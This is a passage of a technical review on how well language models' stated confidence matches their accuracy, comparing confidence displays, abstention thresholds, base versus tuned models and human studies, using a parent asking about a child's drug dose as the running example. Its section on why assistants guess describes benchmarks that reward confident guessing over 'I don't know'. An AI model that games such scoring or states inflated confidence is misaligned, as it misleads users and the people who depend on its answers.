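The paper also reports that five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses at random and states 25%. A score in that range doesn't necessarily mean poor calibration, since a model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 does show poor calibration, because stating 50% every time would have given 0.25.

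More recent models have done well on narrower tasks. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) found a median ECE of 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5. The other 16 language models all had medians above 0.157. In the portrait study, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an average confidence only 0.1 points above its accuracy. But overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in an average, and even the best of the newest models in that study were only about 12 points more confident when right than when wrong.

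GPT-5.6 Sol was far worse calibrated on a different task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models as agents that answer questions from evidence, which is closer to how people use an assistant with web search. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90% to 100%, while Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale. The models were right far less often than their stated confidence implied. A model that is almost calibrated on average when it judges portraits can evidently be badly overconfident when it answers questions from documents.

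The companies had replaced most of these models by December 2026, so the figures may understate what the newest ones can do. Calibration is still a secondary measure in most published results. Scale AI calculates a calibration error from stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions, but ranks the models by accuracy. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is much less prone to hallucination and sycophancy than Sonnet 4.6, but this doesn't show whether the model is right 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure.

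None of these tests shows whether RLCR or DCPO would work as well in a leading model as in one with seven or eight billion parameters, but there are reasons to expect that they would. The argument from scoring rules doesn't depend on model size, and in *ConfidenceBench* the larger model of each generation always had the better Brier score. The training would also be easy to adopt. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's reasoning models already learn through reinforcement learning to think before they answer, so a developer would only need to add a term to the reward.

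Good calibration on one kind of question is less likely to carry over to another. RLCR's expected calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that a much stronger model can have the same problem. Before an assistant tells parents that it is 60% sure of a dose, its developer would have to test it on questions about doses, with web search turned on if users will have it, and repeat the test after each update.

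## The case for abstaining, referring or citing sources instead

Even if a perfectly calibrated assistant tells the parent that its dose has a 60% chance of being right, the parent still has to decide whether to give the medicine. That decision also depends on how much harm a wrong dose would do, how much harm waiting would do, and whether a pharmacist is available. On the fourth position, the assistant should therefore use its confidence to decide how to respond, without showing it to the user. If its confidence is high enough, it answers. Otherwise, it declines, refers the user to an expert, or shows evidence the user can check. OpenAI argues in its web summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that invented facts are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

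### When answering pays

Selective prediction means answering only some questions so as to make fewer errors on those. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for trading errors against refusals. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs c points, and declining scores zero. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it is worth on average

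p − c × (1 − p)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining scores 0, then answering has a positive expected score when the probability of being correct, p, is greater than c ÷ (1 + c). If a wrong dose loses 9 points, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point and 99% for a penalty of 99.

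The rule fails if the assistant's confidence is wrong. Suppose it is 95% confident in doses that are right only 70% of the time. At that confidence, answering should gain 0.95 − 9 × 0.05 = 0.5 points on average, so the assistant answers. The true average is 0.7 − 9 × 0.3 = −2, so it would do better to decline all of these questions and score zero.

A high threshold also means fewer answers. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026), a treatment recommendation system reached 97% to 99% precision when it was limited to its most confident recommendations, but these covered just 14% to 18% of cases. Clinicians would have had to handle the rest without it.

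### Scoring confidence by the decisions it leads to

Wu and colleagues built the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), the scoring scheme behind their recalibration results, by applying this rule at every threshold from 0 to 1. An answer with confidence s scores s if it is right and s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is s + (1 − p) × ln(1 − s). This is highest when s = p, so an assistant scores best by reporting its true chance of being right.

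BAS penalises confident errors much more heavily than ECE does. A person who demands 98% confidence loses 49 points by accepting a wrong answer, and a label of 99% leads even that person to accept it. When the label on a wrong answer rises from 90% to 99%, the gap that ECE measures grows by only 0.09, but the BAS loss grows from 1.4 points to 3.6. Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two models that each answer four questions, the first two correctly and the last two wrongly:

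| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Model B | 90%, 90% | 99%, 1% | 0.30 | −0.45 |

Real models can differ in the same way. On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 and a medium-sized Mistral model had almost the same ECE (68.1% and 68.8%), but Llama's BAS was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26. Llama's confidence was near 100% on more of its wrong answers.

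The type of question mattered too. All twelve models in the study had a positive BAS on medical exam questions, from 0.39 to 0.76, and a negative one on SimpleQA. Following a model's stated confidence would have been better than ignoring the model on the medical questions, but worse on SimpleQA.

The lowest scores depend partly on where the team capped confidence. A wrong answer given with 100% confidence would lose infinitely many points, so the team counted 100% as 99.99%, which limits the loss to about 8.2 points. A 99% cap would have limited it to 3.6.

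BAS weights every threshold equally, which is also debatable. Half the weight goes to people who would accept an answer that is more likely wrong than right, a strange assumption for drug doses. Wu and colleagues offer a version that weights each threshold t by 3t², so thresholds above 50% get seven eighths of the weight. With these weights, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on the medical questions and from −0.48 to −0.93 on SimpleQA.

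### Why assistants guess

Declining to answer is often better than guessing, but assistants still guess a lot, in part because benchmarks reward it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give it a lower mark than an answer with factual errors. Developers choose between models partly by these scores. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better than declining whenever the search fails.

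The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold in each question. For example, the instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because a wrong answer loses 9 points, a right answer gains 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. Some human exams, such as India's JEE, already announce a penalty for wrong answers. The paper acknowledges that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of a mistake, which varies with the problem, the application and the users. If each question states its penalty, nobody has to agree on a single figure, and one model could in principle do best at every penalty.

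Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, developed the proposal further and tested it on SimpleQA. Two smaller OpenAI models show what ordinary marking encourages:

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no marking scheme stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no marking scheme stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
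| GPT-5-mini, told to make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the first two rows, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. The last two rows are more informative because they come from the same model. When GPT-5-mini declined more often, it gave 5.8 fewer right answers and 55.9 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. This is worthwhile unless a wrong answer does less than about a tenth as much harm as a right one does good.

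Kalai and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the instructions stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four averaged below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher. Newer models from these companies may do better. One simple safeguard was to have the model answer twice and decline if the answers disagreed. When the instructions stated no marking scheme, this reduced Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 with 1 point deducted per error. A leaderboard based on accuracy would therefore rank the safer version lower. The safeguard can't catch a false answer that the model gives both times.

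Stating a threshold helps only if the model can follow it, and an earlier attempt to train this ability failed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a likely reason. In a common training method, the model answers each question several times, and the software subtracts the average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, rewards of 1 and −1 stay the same, but rewards of 1 and −9 also become 1 and −1. Training then penalizes a −9 mistake no more than a −1 mistake.

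He and colleagues dropped the division and gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets, which would otherwise have made training unstable. As the user's target rose from 10% to 90%, their smaller model went from declining about 19% of questions to declining 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. On a checked version of SimpleQA, even the larger model fell short of the requested accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points. *I-CALM* (2026) tries to get similar behaviour without extra training by stating the payoffs in the prompt.

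### What to show instead

The simplest alternative to a percentage is a source. If the assistant links to a hospital page with the rule of 15 mg per kilogram, the parent can check the rule and multiply it by the child's weight, whereas a wrong percentage gives them nothing to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense see evidence as a complement to calibration, because confidence concerns when to believe an answer and evidence concerns why. They mean the training examples that influenced the answer, however, and they consider the methods for finding these immature. Assistants can already link to web pages, but a page may be wrong or give the dose for a different form of the drug, and the parent has to open it to find out.

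A second alternative is a record of past performance, such as "Pharmacists checked 200 of this assistant's answers about children's doses, and 184 were right." This describes a group of answers, not the one on the screen. People can audit it, and it requires neither a base model nor token probabilities. The standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 200), or about 2 percentage points. However, a routine dose and an unusual one get the same label. A narrower group would be more relevant but have fewer cases, and with only 10 the standard error would be about 9 points at the same accuracy. The record also goes out of date when the developer changes the model. Researchers have tested in experiments whether either alternative improves people's decisions.

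The third is referral, which is more useful than a bare refusal if the assistant explains whom to ask and what to ask them. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) distinguishes a model that needs more information about the patient from one that needs to pass the case to a clinician. Most tests of clinical models miss this distinction, which is lost when the only options are "answer" and "abstain". If a children's medicine comes in two strengths, for example, the assistant should first ask which bottle the parent has, and send them to a pharmacist only if it is still unsure.

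How much a referral helps depends on whether the user can reach anyone. Suppose that declining is worth v points instead of zero. Then answering pays only when

p > (c + v) ÷ (1 + c)

If c = 9 and there is a pharmacist next door, v might be 0.5, which raises the threshold to 95%. If nobody is available and leaving the child untreated is dangerous, v might be −3, which lowers it to 60%. The assistant usually doesn't know which of these situations the parent is in.

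Even experts may respond badly when a model abstains. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than they did without a model. If that finding generalizes, a hospital can't assume that clinicians will do as well after an abstention as they would have without the model.

### Who chooses the threshold

When an assistant declines to answer, its threshold for declining implies a judgement about how much an error would harm the user, and the user may never learn what that judgement was. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found such a threshold in GPT-4o. Without any instruction about when to abstain, the model declined about half the time when its confidence, after temperature scaling, was 77%. Under the rule for selective answering, that threshold implies that a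 wrong answer is about 3.3 times as bad as a right answer is good. The threshold may be suitable for a quiz question but far too low for a question about a drug dose.

No single confidence threshold suits everyone, because a wrong answer harms some people more than others. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right, and a right answer gains the user 1 point. A pharmacist who will look up the dose anyway might lose only 1 point if the answer is wrong, so seeing it is worth 0.6 points on average. For a parent who would lose 9 points, it is worth −1. A 90% threshold would withhold an answer that is useful to the pharmacist, and a 50% threshold would show the parent an answer that does more harm than good on average. If the assistant displayed "80%", each could decide whether to rely on the answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold in real conversations.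 They also note that OpenAI's published guidelines rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, without saying by how much.

The charge of paternalism is serious, but pharmacists also refuse to guess at doses, and few people object. Kalai and colleagues suggest that it may often be better to withhold doubtful answers, especially from people who ignore warnings of low confidence. The developer could also make the rule public ("I give doses only when I expect to be right at least nine times in ten") and let users change it or ask for a best guess. But users could then infer whether the assistant's confidence is at least 90% from whether it answers. This amounts to a confidence display with two levels, so the remaining disagreement with the other positions is about how detailed the display should be.

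Frequent refusals are a problem even when the threshold is public. With a 90% threshold, the assistant would refuse to give a dose it considered 60% likely to be correct, and the parent would lose whatever help that answer contained. The assistant can reduce the loss by giving the part it is sure of, for example that the dose depends on the child's weight and that the package has a table. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* mentions leaving out doubtful details as one way to signal uncertainty without refusing altogether.

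A hidden score still has to be calibrated. Like a displayed score, it could be base-model confidence, a corrected score or the assistant's stated confidence. It can be somewhat less precise, because it only has to place each answer on the correct side of the threshold. If the threshold is 90%, giving a score of 60% to an answer with a 30% chance of being right does no harm. But scores above 90% have to be reliable, and overconfident models make their most damaging errors in that range.

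Outsiders also have more trouble finding mistakes in a hidden score, because they see only answers and refusals. *OmniMed-Jev* cites evidence that abstention can harm patients with under-represented conditions even when the average calibration error looks small. Suppose that 2% of questions concern a rare disease, and that the system is 95% confident in its answers to them but right only half the time. These answers add only 0.009 to the ECE, but if a right answer earns the user 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, the user loses an average of 4 points on each.

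## Are base models better calibrated, and on which questions?

An assistant's stated confidence has to match how often its answers are right, whether it shows that confidence to users or uses it privately to decide when to decline. Using the base model's probabilities makes sense only if they are better calibrated than the assistant's own. They usually are for short factual questions that an open model answers directly. The advantage often disappears when the model reasons at length first. The main comparisons barely cover medicine or law.

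### Short factual answers

In September 2026, Huang and colleagues compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. PopQA, which turns entries in the database Wikidata into questions about people, places and works, supplied 12,509 of the questions, and TriviaQA supplied 9,758. Each model gave its most probable answer, and software checked the answer against lists of accepted names. The model's confidence was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

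| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | Errors at 95% confidence or more, base | Errors at 95% confidence or more, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 97 | 1,366 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 50 | 1,768 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 38 | 596 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 56 | 560 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 104 | 2,061 |

The tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many of these confident errors. The marking software is unlikely to be the cause, because two people checked 500 of the confident errors by hand and confirmed that 493 were wrong.

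The increase is so large partly because the tuned models express high confidence more often. They gave 95% or more to between 24% and 40% of their answers, compared with 6% to 13% for the base models. The error rate among these answers matters more to someone reading a display. By the paper's counts, it was about 3% to 4% for the base models and 10% to 26% for the tuned ones. A label of "95% or more" would therefore have been accurate for the base models but badly misleading for the tuned ones.

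These figures describe the base model's confidence in its own answers, but a display would use the base model to score the assistant's answers. That is harder, and BaseCal's average error on the more difficult datasets was above 0.26.

Puzzlingly, the base models were also 8 to 11 percentage points more accurate than the tuned models. When an overconfident model loses ten points of accuracy at the same confidence, its ECE rises by about 0.10. The tuned models' lower accuracy could therefore account for roughly a fifth to two fifths of the increase in ECE, depending on the model.

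The paper's results conflict on whether tuning lowered accuracy. The main results show Mistral 7B's accuracy falling from 52% to 42%, while the breakdown by dataset implies a rise from about 36% to 48% and shows accuracy rising in every other model too. The two sets of results can't describe the same runs. Both show worse calibration after tuning, and in the breakdown ECE is 0.019 to 0.045 for the base models and 0.198 to 0.395 for the tuned ones. The direction of the effect on calibration is therefore much better supported than its exact size.

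### How much the prompt contributes

The two kinds of model also received different prompts. The prompt for the base models was an instruction to reply with only a name, followed by two worked examples, one of which asked for the capital of France. The prompt for the tuned models gave the same instruction in their usual chat format, without the examples. Examples can change both how often a model is right and how much probability it assigns to a bare name coming next.

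As a control, Huang and colleagues removed the chat format from three of the tuned models. The number of errors at 95% confidence or more was:

| Model | Base | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

With the plain prompt, the tuned models still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many confident errors as the base models, so the chat format can't be the whole explanation. The paper describes the base and plain prompts as identical, but in the appendix templates the plain prompt contains only the question, without the base prompt's instruction and examples. The control therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the changed weights.

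The numbers also don't support the paper's conclusion that the weights account for most of the increase. Removing the chat format eliminated about half of the additional errors in Mistral, two thirds in Qwen3 and 85% in Llama 3. Some of that drop may be due to answer length. Without examples to copy, a tuned model may answer in a full sentence, whose less predictable words pull the average probability below 95%. This clearly happened in another of the paper's tests. A version of Mistral with instruction tuning alone, which wrote answers of about 11 tokens, made only 13 errors at 95% confidence or more, compared with 186 for its base model. At a threshold of 80%, it made 1,473 errors and the base model made 1,341.

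A better test uses Tülu 3, a tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published a checkpoint after each stage of training. The answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so length can't explain the trend:

| Stage | Errors at 95% confidence or more | Share of such answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% |
| After instruction tuning | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | 621 | 12% |
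| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 852 | 13% |

Every stage made confident answers less reliable. In this model, at least, neither instruction tuning nor preference training was solely responsible.

### Multiple-choice answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effects of tuning and chat format more cleanly in June 2026. They took six pairs of models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and tested them on MMLU. Each tuned model answered once with exactly the prompt that the base model received and once in its chat format. The averages over the six pairs were:

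| Model and prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain prompt | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Tuned, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Tuning added 0.131 to the ECE, and the chat format added another 0.027. Both increases appeared in all six pairs. Accuracy also rose, so a loss of accuracy can't explain the worse calibration, although it could partly explain it in Huang's comparison. The chat format mattered much less here than in Huang's comparison, plausibly because a one-letter reply leaves little room for the format to change what the model writes.

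The paper describes scoring all four options of each question, but its ECE figures almost certainly cover only the chosen answers. A model that is right 58% of the time and always certain would have an ECE of 0.42 on its chosen answers and only 0.21 over all four options. The smaller Gemma model was right 58% of the time and had an ECE of 0.42. The sample also seems to have been small. Fifteen of the eighteen published accuracies are multiples of 1/285, which suggests 285 questions, or five from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few questions, the chat format's 1.1-point gain in accuracy could easily be chance, but the effect of tuning on ECE is much too large to be.

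If the figures do describe chosen answers, they can be compared with a simple display that labels every answer with the model's average accuracy, such as "right about 75% of the time". All six base models had better Brier scores than this label would have given them, but four of the six tuned models in chat format had worse ones. Users of those four would have been better off with the fixed label than with the model's own probabilities.

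When the team used the probability of "true" instead, tuning again raised the ECE in all six pairs, but the chat format then lowered it in three.

The tuned models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn rather than the user's, and this made their calibration worse. Expected calibration error (ECE) was higher by an average of 0.098 for the probability of "true", 0.179 for written percentages and 0.261 for a verbal scale. A developer can therefore improve calibration by moving the assistant's answer into the user's turn before asking how likely it is to be right. For the probability of "true", this would close roughly half of the average calibration gap between the tuned and base models without running a second model. Running the base model as well would make sense only if its remaining advantage justified the extra expense.

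### Results that point the other way

Tuning improved calibration in a small study from January 2026. Cataneo (2026) reports in *Resisting Correction* that the ECE of Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics problems fell from 0.65 to 0.28. The result deserves attention because the study used a true base model, but Cataneo doesn't specify which measure of confidence the ECE is based on. Cataneo recorded token probabilities and also asked the models for written percentages, often after suggesting a figure such as 25% or 95% to see whether they would repeat it.

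If the ECE came from written percentages, a large error in the base model is unsurprising, since base models are poor at writing them. If it came from token probabilities, the result counts more against the first position. Cataneo found almost no correlation between the base model's highest token probability and whether its answer was right (r = 0.035). But Nakkiran and colleagues found base models well calibrated on the same set of problems when the models answered immediately and confidence was measured by agreement among samples. The most likely explanation is that a token probability taken from the middle of a calculation carries little information about the final answer. Cataneo's study tested only one model, with three billion parameters, on one type of question, so it justifies some caution about the first position but is weak evidence against it.

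The reinforcement-learning study by Ma and colleagues reports large calibration errors for a model labelled "Base", but these are not evidence about base models because that model had already gone through post-training. Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, its ECE was 0.311 when the team used token probabilities and 0.435 when the model stated its confidence. The model is the released Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning switched off, and "Base" means only that it had not yet received the additional training under study. Huang and colleagues list the same release as their tuned model and use a separate one, Qwen3-8B-Base, as the base.

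The study does show that a falling ECE can hide growing confidence. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the average ECE, measured from token probabilities, from 0.311 to 0.248, while accuracy rose from 49% to 60%. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the model's average confidence rose during training from about 0.88 to above 0.98, though it still solved fewer than half of them.

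Older experiments by Zhu and colleagues offer a better counterexample. One pass of tuning on conversations written by volunteers improved LLaMA-7B's calibration on MMLU, but more passes reversed the gain. Tuning only a small set of added parameters also harmed calibration less than tuning the whole model. Light tuning can therefore leave calibration intact, though leading assistants go through far more training than this.

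### Rare facts

The base model's advantage looks most useful on questions about obscure subjects. A question about an obscure drug is more dangerous than one about paracetamol, because the assistant is more likely to be wrong and the user is less likely to notice. PopQA records how often people view the Wikipedia page of each question's subject. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the tuned models' confident errors were most common for subjects with between 10 and 10,000 views a month. The base models usually gave low probabilities when they didn't know the answer. Their ECE was only slightly higher on PopQA (0.028 to 0.045) than on TriviaQA (0.019 to 0.036), which has more questions about well-known subjects.

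Nakkiran and colleagues sampled direct answers from base models and found good calibration, including on SimpleQA, a benchmark built from questions that strong models often got wrong. Two quite different ways of measuring confidence therefore both indicate that base models tend to be unsure about obscure facts they don't know.

On such questions, the probabilities can probably serve only as a warning. When Mistral 7B was confidently wrong on PopQA, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 42nd among the possible next tokens, compared with 6th on TriviaQA. Listing the runner-up doses for an obscure drug might therefore just give the parent more wrong doses.

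### Answers reached by reasoning

Base models lose much of their calibration when they work through a problem in steps. In Nakkiran and colleagues' tests on school mathematics, the models became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the samples. If 30 of 50 attempts agree on an answer that is nearly certain to be right, the display shows 60%. For a drug dose, underconfidence is safer than overconfidence, but it could lead a parent to withhold medicine their child needs.

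This fits the team's theory, which requires the model to predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing. To test this, the team took five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and trained a small add-on for each to predict the spread of the model's final answers from the question alone. Both the add-ons' predictions and the models' calibration were worst mainly when the models reasoned in steps. The reasoning improves the answer because the model couldn't have reached it immediately, which is also why the model couldn't have predicted in advance how likely it was to reach it.

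Tuned models vary more in calibration than the earlier comparisons suggest. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* repeated OpenAI's GPT-4 test on base, tuned and reasoning models from five developers, with questions ranging from MMLU to GPQA, a set of science questions difficult even for experts. Many of the tuned models put nearly all their probability on one option, whether or not it was right.

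Mistral's models were an exception. Huang and colleagues found that two Mistral models were severely overconfident when writing short answers. Good calibration on multiple choice may therefore not carry over to free text, even for models from the same company.

Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early and were then almost certain of it. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options in their written reasoning, and their final probabilities were about as well calibrated as the base models' or better. The paper suggests that training choices explain the difference, but the developers don't disclose enough to test this. If this is right, a developer could get calibrated probabilities from the assistant itself, without the base model.

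The same paper compared four ways of scoring long answers, such as worked solutions in physics and chemistry. Written percentages and the probability models assigned to "true" had little relation to accuracy, but the share of ten samples that reached the same final answer was well calibrated across model families and datasets. The samples all came from tuned and reasoning models because the base models couldn't follow the long-form tasks well enough to be tested.

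This result and those of Zollo and colleagues favour sampling the assistant over consulting the base model when the assistant reasons before it answers. Apart from the computation that sampling requires, the main reservation is that each of these questions had one option or number as its answer, which makes agreement easy to count.

### Medicine and law

There is good evidence that small tuned models are overconfident about medicine. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two tuned models with seven billion parameters on medical exam questions and found expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.242 and 0.486. Rescaling the scores with a single temperature removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error. The scores were somewhat useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.73.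 When Qwen2.5 answered only the 20% of English questions it was most confident about, its error rate fell from 44% to 10%.

Mariya didn't test the base versions, so the study can't show whether they would have done better, but it suggests that a developer with marked medical questions may not need a base version.

*Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) asked models to judge whether medical statements were true. Models specialised in medicine were better calibrated than general ones, although one, Meditron-7B, was overconfident when its probabilities were between 0.4 and 0.8. This suggests that calibration may depend on the training data as well as the stage of training. A general base model could be well calibrated on trivia and still need its calibration checked on drug interactions.

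The best support for base models in medicine is indirect. DACA worked well on medical exam questions, and it would have been unlikely to if the base models' confidence had been far off where the two models agreed. But exam questions are multiple choice, unlike a parent's question about a dose.

MMLU includes questions on both medicine and law, but an average over its 57 subjects doesn't show how a model does on any one of them. If Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did use five questions per subject, their data couldn't support a separate figure for law. None of the comparisons above tests the more important question for law, which is whether a base model gives low probability to a court decision that doesn't exist. The results on rare facts give some reason for optimism, since a model that hasn't learned a real case might spread its probability over many possible names. But legal citations follow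 a strict format, so most of the tokens in an invented one would be easy to predict, and their average probability could be high even though the case doesn't exist.

### New facts and retrieved documents

A base model's probabilities don't reflect changes made after its training data ends. Suppose a health authority later lowers the recommended dose of a drug from 15 mg per kilogram to 12. The base model might still give 90% to the old dose, because nearly everything about the drug in its training data supported it. That probability was reasonable given the training data but is wrong for a parent asking today. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data.

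If a drug came onto the market after training ended, its name would not be in the training data, so the model would probably spread its probability over many doses, much as it does for obscure people in PopQA. The display would show a low figure, which is the right warning. Changed facts are more dangerous than new ones because nothing in the training data would lower the model's confidence in the old answer. A developer could measure the problem by collecting recommendations that changed after the training data ended and checking how much probability the base model still gives to the old ones.

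Assistants often avoid this problem by searching the web, but none of the comparisons between base and tuned models described here gave the models documents to read, so it would be risky to assume that the base model's advantage carries over to answers drawn from search results. Either model could easily copy a dose from a page, so both could be equally overconfident when the page is wrong or describes another form of the drug. A useful test would include pages with errors, pages about similar drugs and pairs of pages that contradict each other.

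### From small models to leading assistants

All five of Huang's pairs have between 7 and 14 billion parameters. The other studies include some larger models, but none above 72 billion. The leading assistants are presumably much larger and certainly more accurate, so it matters how the gap changes with size. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results allow a rough check, because they tested a smaller and a larger model in each family. The ECE of the tuned model in chat format exceeded that of its base model by:

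| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion) | 0.36 | 0.14 |

In each family, the larger model's gap was about half the smaller model's or less. Higher accuracy may explain much of this, because a model that is right 60% of the time can be overconfident by up to 40 points on average, while one that is right 95% of the time can be overconfident by at most 5. Apart from this limit, Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration in overconfident models. A leading assistant that almost always gets common doses right will therefore look well calibrated on them however it was trained, and also showing the base model's probability could add very little. Any large benefit would have to come from questions that the assistant often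 gets wrong.

Size alone doesn't remove confident errors on such questions. In Huang and colleagues' main results, the tuned Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters was more accurate than the one with 8 billion but made confident errors on more of the questions (9.3% versus 7.9%).

The effect of a base model's size on its calibration depends on the test. Zhu and colleagues examined eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. On MMLU, the larger models had lower ECEs, mostly because they were less confident in their guesses; all eight did only slightly better than chance. Nakkiran and colleagues saw no trend with size when they grouped direct answers by meaning. Neither study suggests that calibration worsens as base models grow, but neither included a model as capable as today's leading ones.

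Papers published in 2026 still cite OpenAI's 2023 plots for GPT-4 as evidence about a leading company's base model, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found nothing newer in the later reports they checked. The companies have both the base and tuned models, and to repeat the GPT-4 test they need only a set of questions with known answers and the models' probabilities. To decide whether to display confidence in drug doses, they would also need to test written answers, with reasoning and web search switched on, and score the assistant's answer instead of the base model's.

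## Do people decide better when they see a confidence figure?

Even a well-calibrated figure helps a parent only if they understand it and act differently because of it. Without one, people have to judge an answer by how it is written, and they tend to believe the answer too readily.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on how well people judge whether a model's answer is right. In the first set, 122 people read questions from MMLU and TriviaQA with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models were right on 50% to 63% of the questions, and participants generally overestimated their accuracy. In the second set, another 179 people read explanations of three lengths, each worded to express low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made people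 more confident in the answer even when the answer was no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's own confidence, people's estimates came closer to the model's accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better.

The participants saw no number, and the confidence behind the wording came from tuned models. The main results also concern what people believed about an answer, not what they would do with it. Experiments on displays measure at least four things: trust (how reliable people think the AI is), agreement (how often their final answer matches the AI's), checking (whether they look the answer up) and the accuracy of the final decision. A display can change one of these without changing the others. For instance, a warning that makes people reject one in five of the AI's recommended doses at random lowers agreement, but people reject right and wrong doses at the same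 rate.

### What a wrong figure costs

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs. For each photograph, participants chose one of three cities, saw an AI's suggestion with a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, and only the average percentage differed:

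| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy | Noticed the miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% | 69.6% | 7.2 points | 26% |

Confidence figures that were off by an average of 10 points in either direction removed roughly two fifths of the advice's benefit. Figures that were too low led people to reject right answers (under-reliance), and figures that were too high led them to accept wrong ones (over-reliance). The three groups reported similar trust in the AI, so measuring trust alone would not have revealed the harm.

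Errors this large are common among the confidence figures a developer might display. On three of Tan and colleagues' five datasets, base-model confidence had an expected calibration error larger than this. Expected calibration error isn't identical to a gap between averages, but the comparison suggests that calibration has to be quite good before a percentage is safe to show.

Warning people that an AI's confidence figures were miscalibrated didn't solve the problem. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and gave them feedback during a practice phase. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised that it was miscalibrated. But they also lost trust in its answers, which were as accurate as before. It would have been more sensible to adjust only the confidence figures, for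 example by subtracting 10 points if the AI was 10 points too confident. People accepted fewer of the overconfident AI's wrong answers but rejected more of its right ones, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

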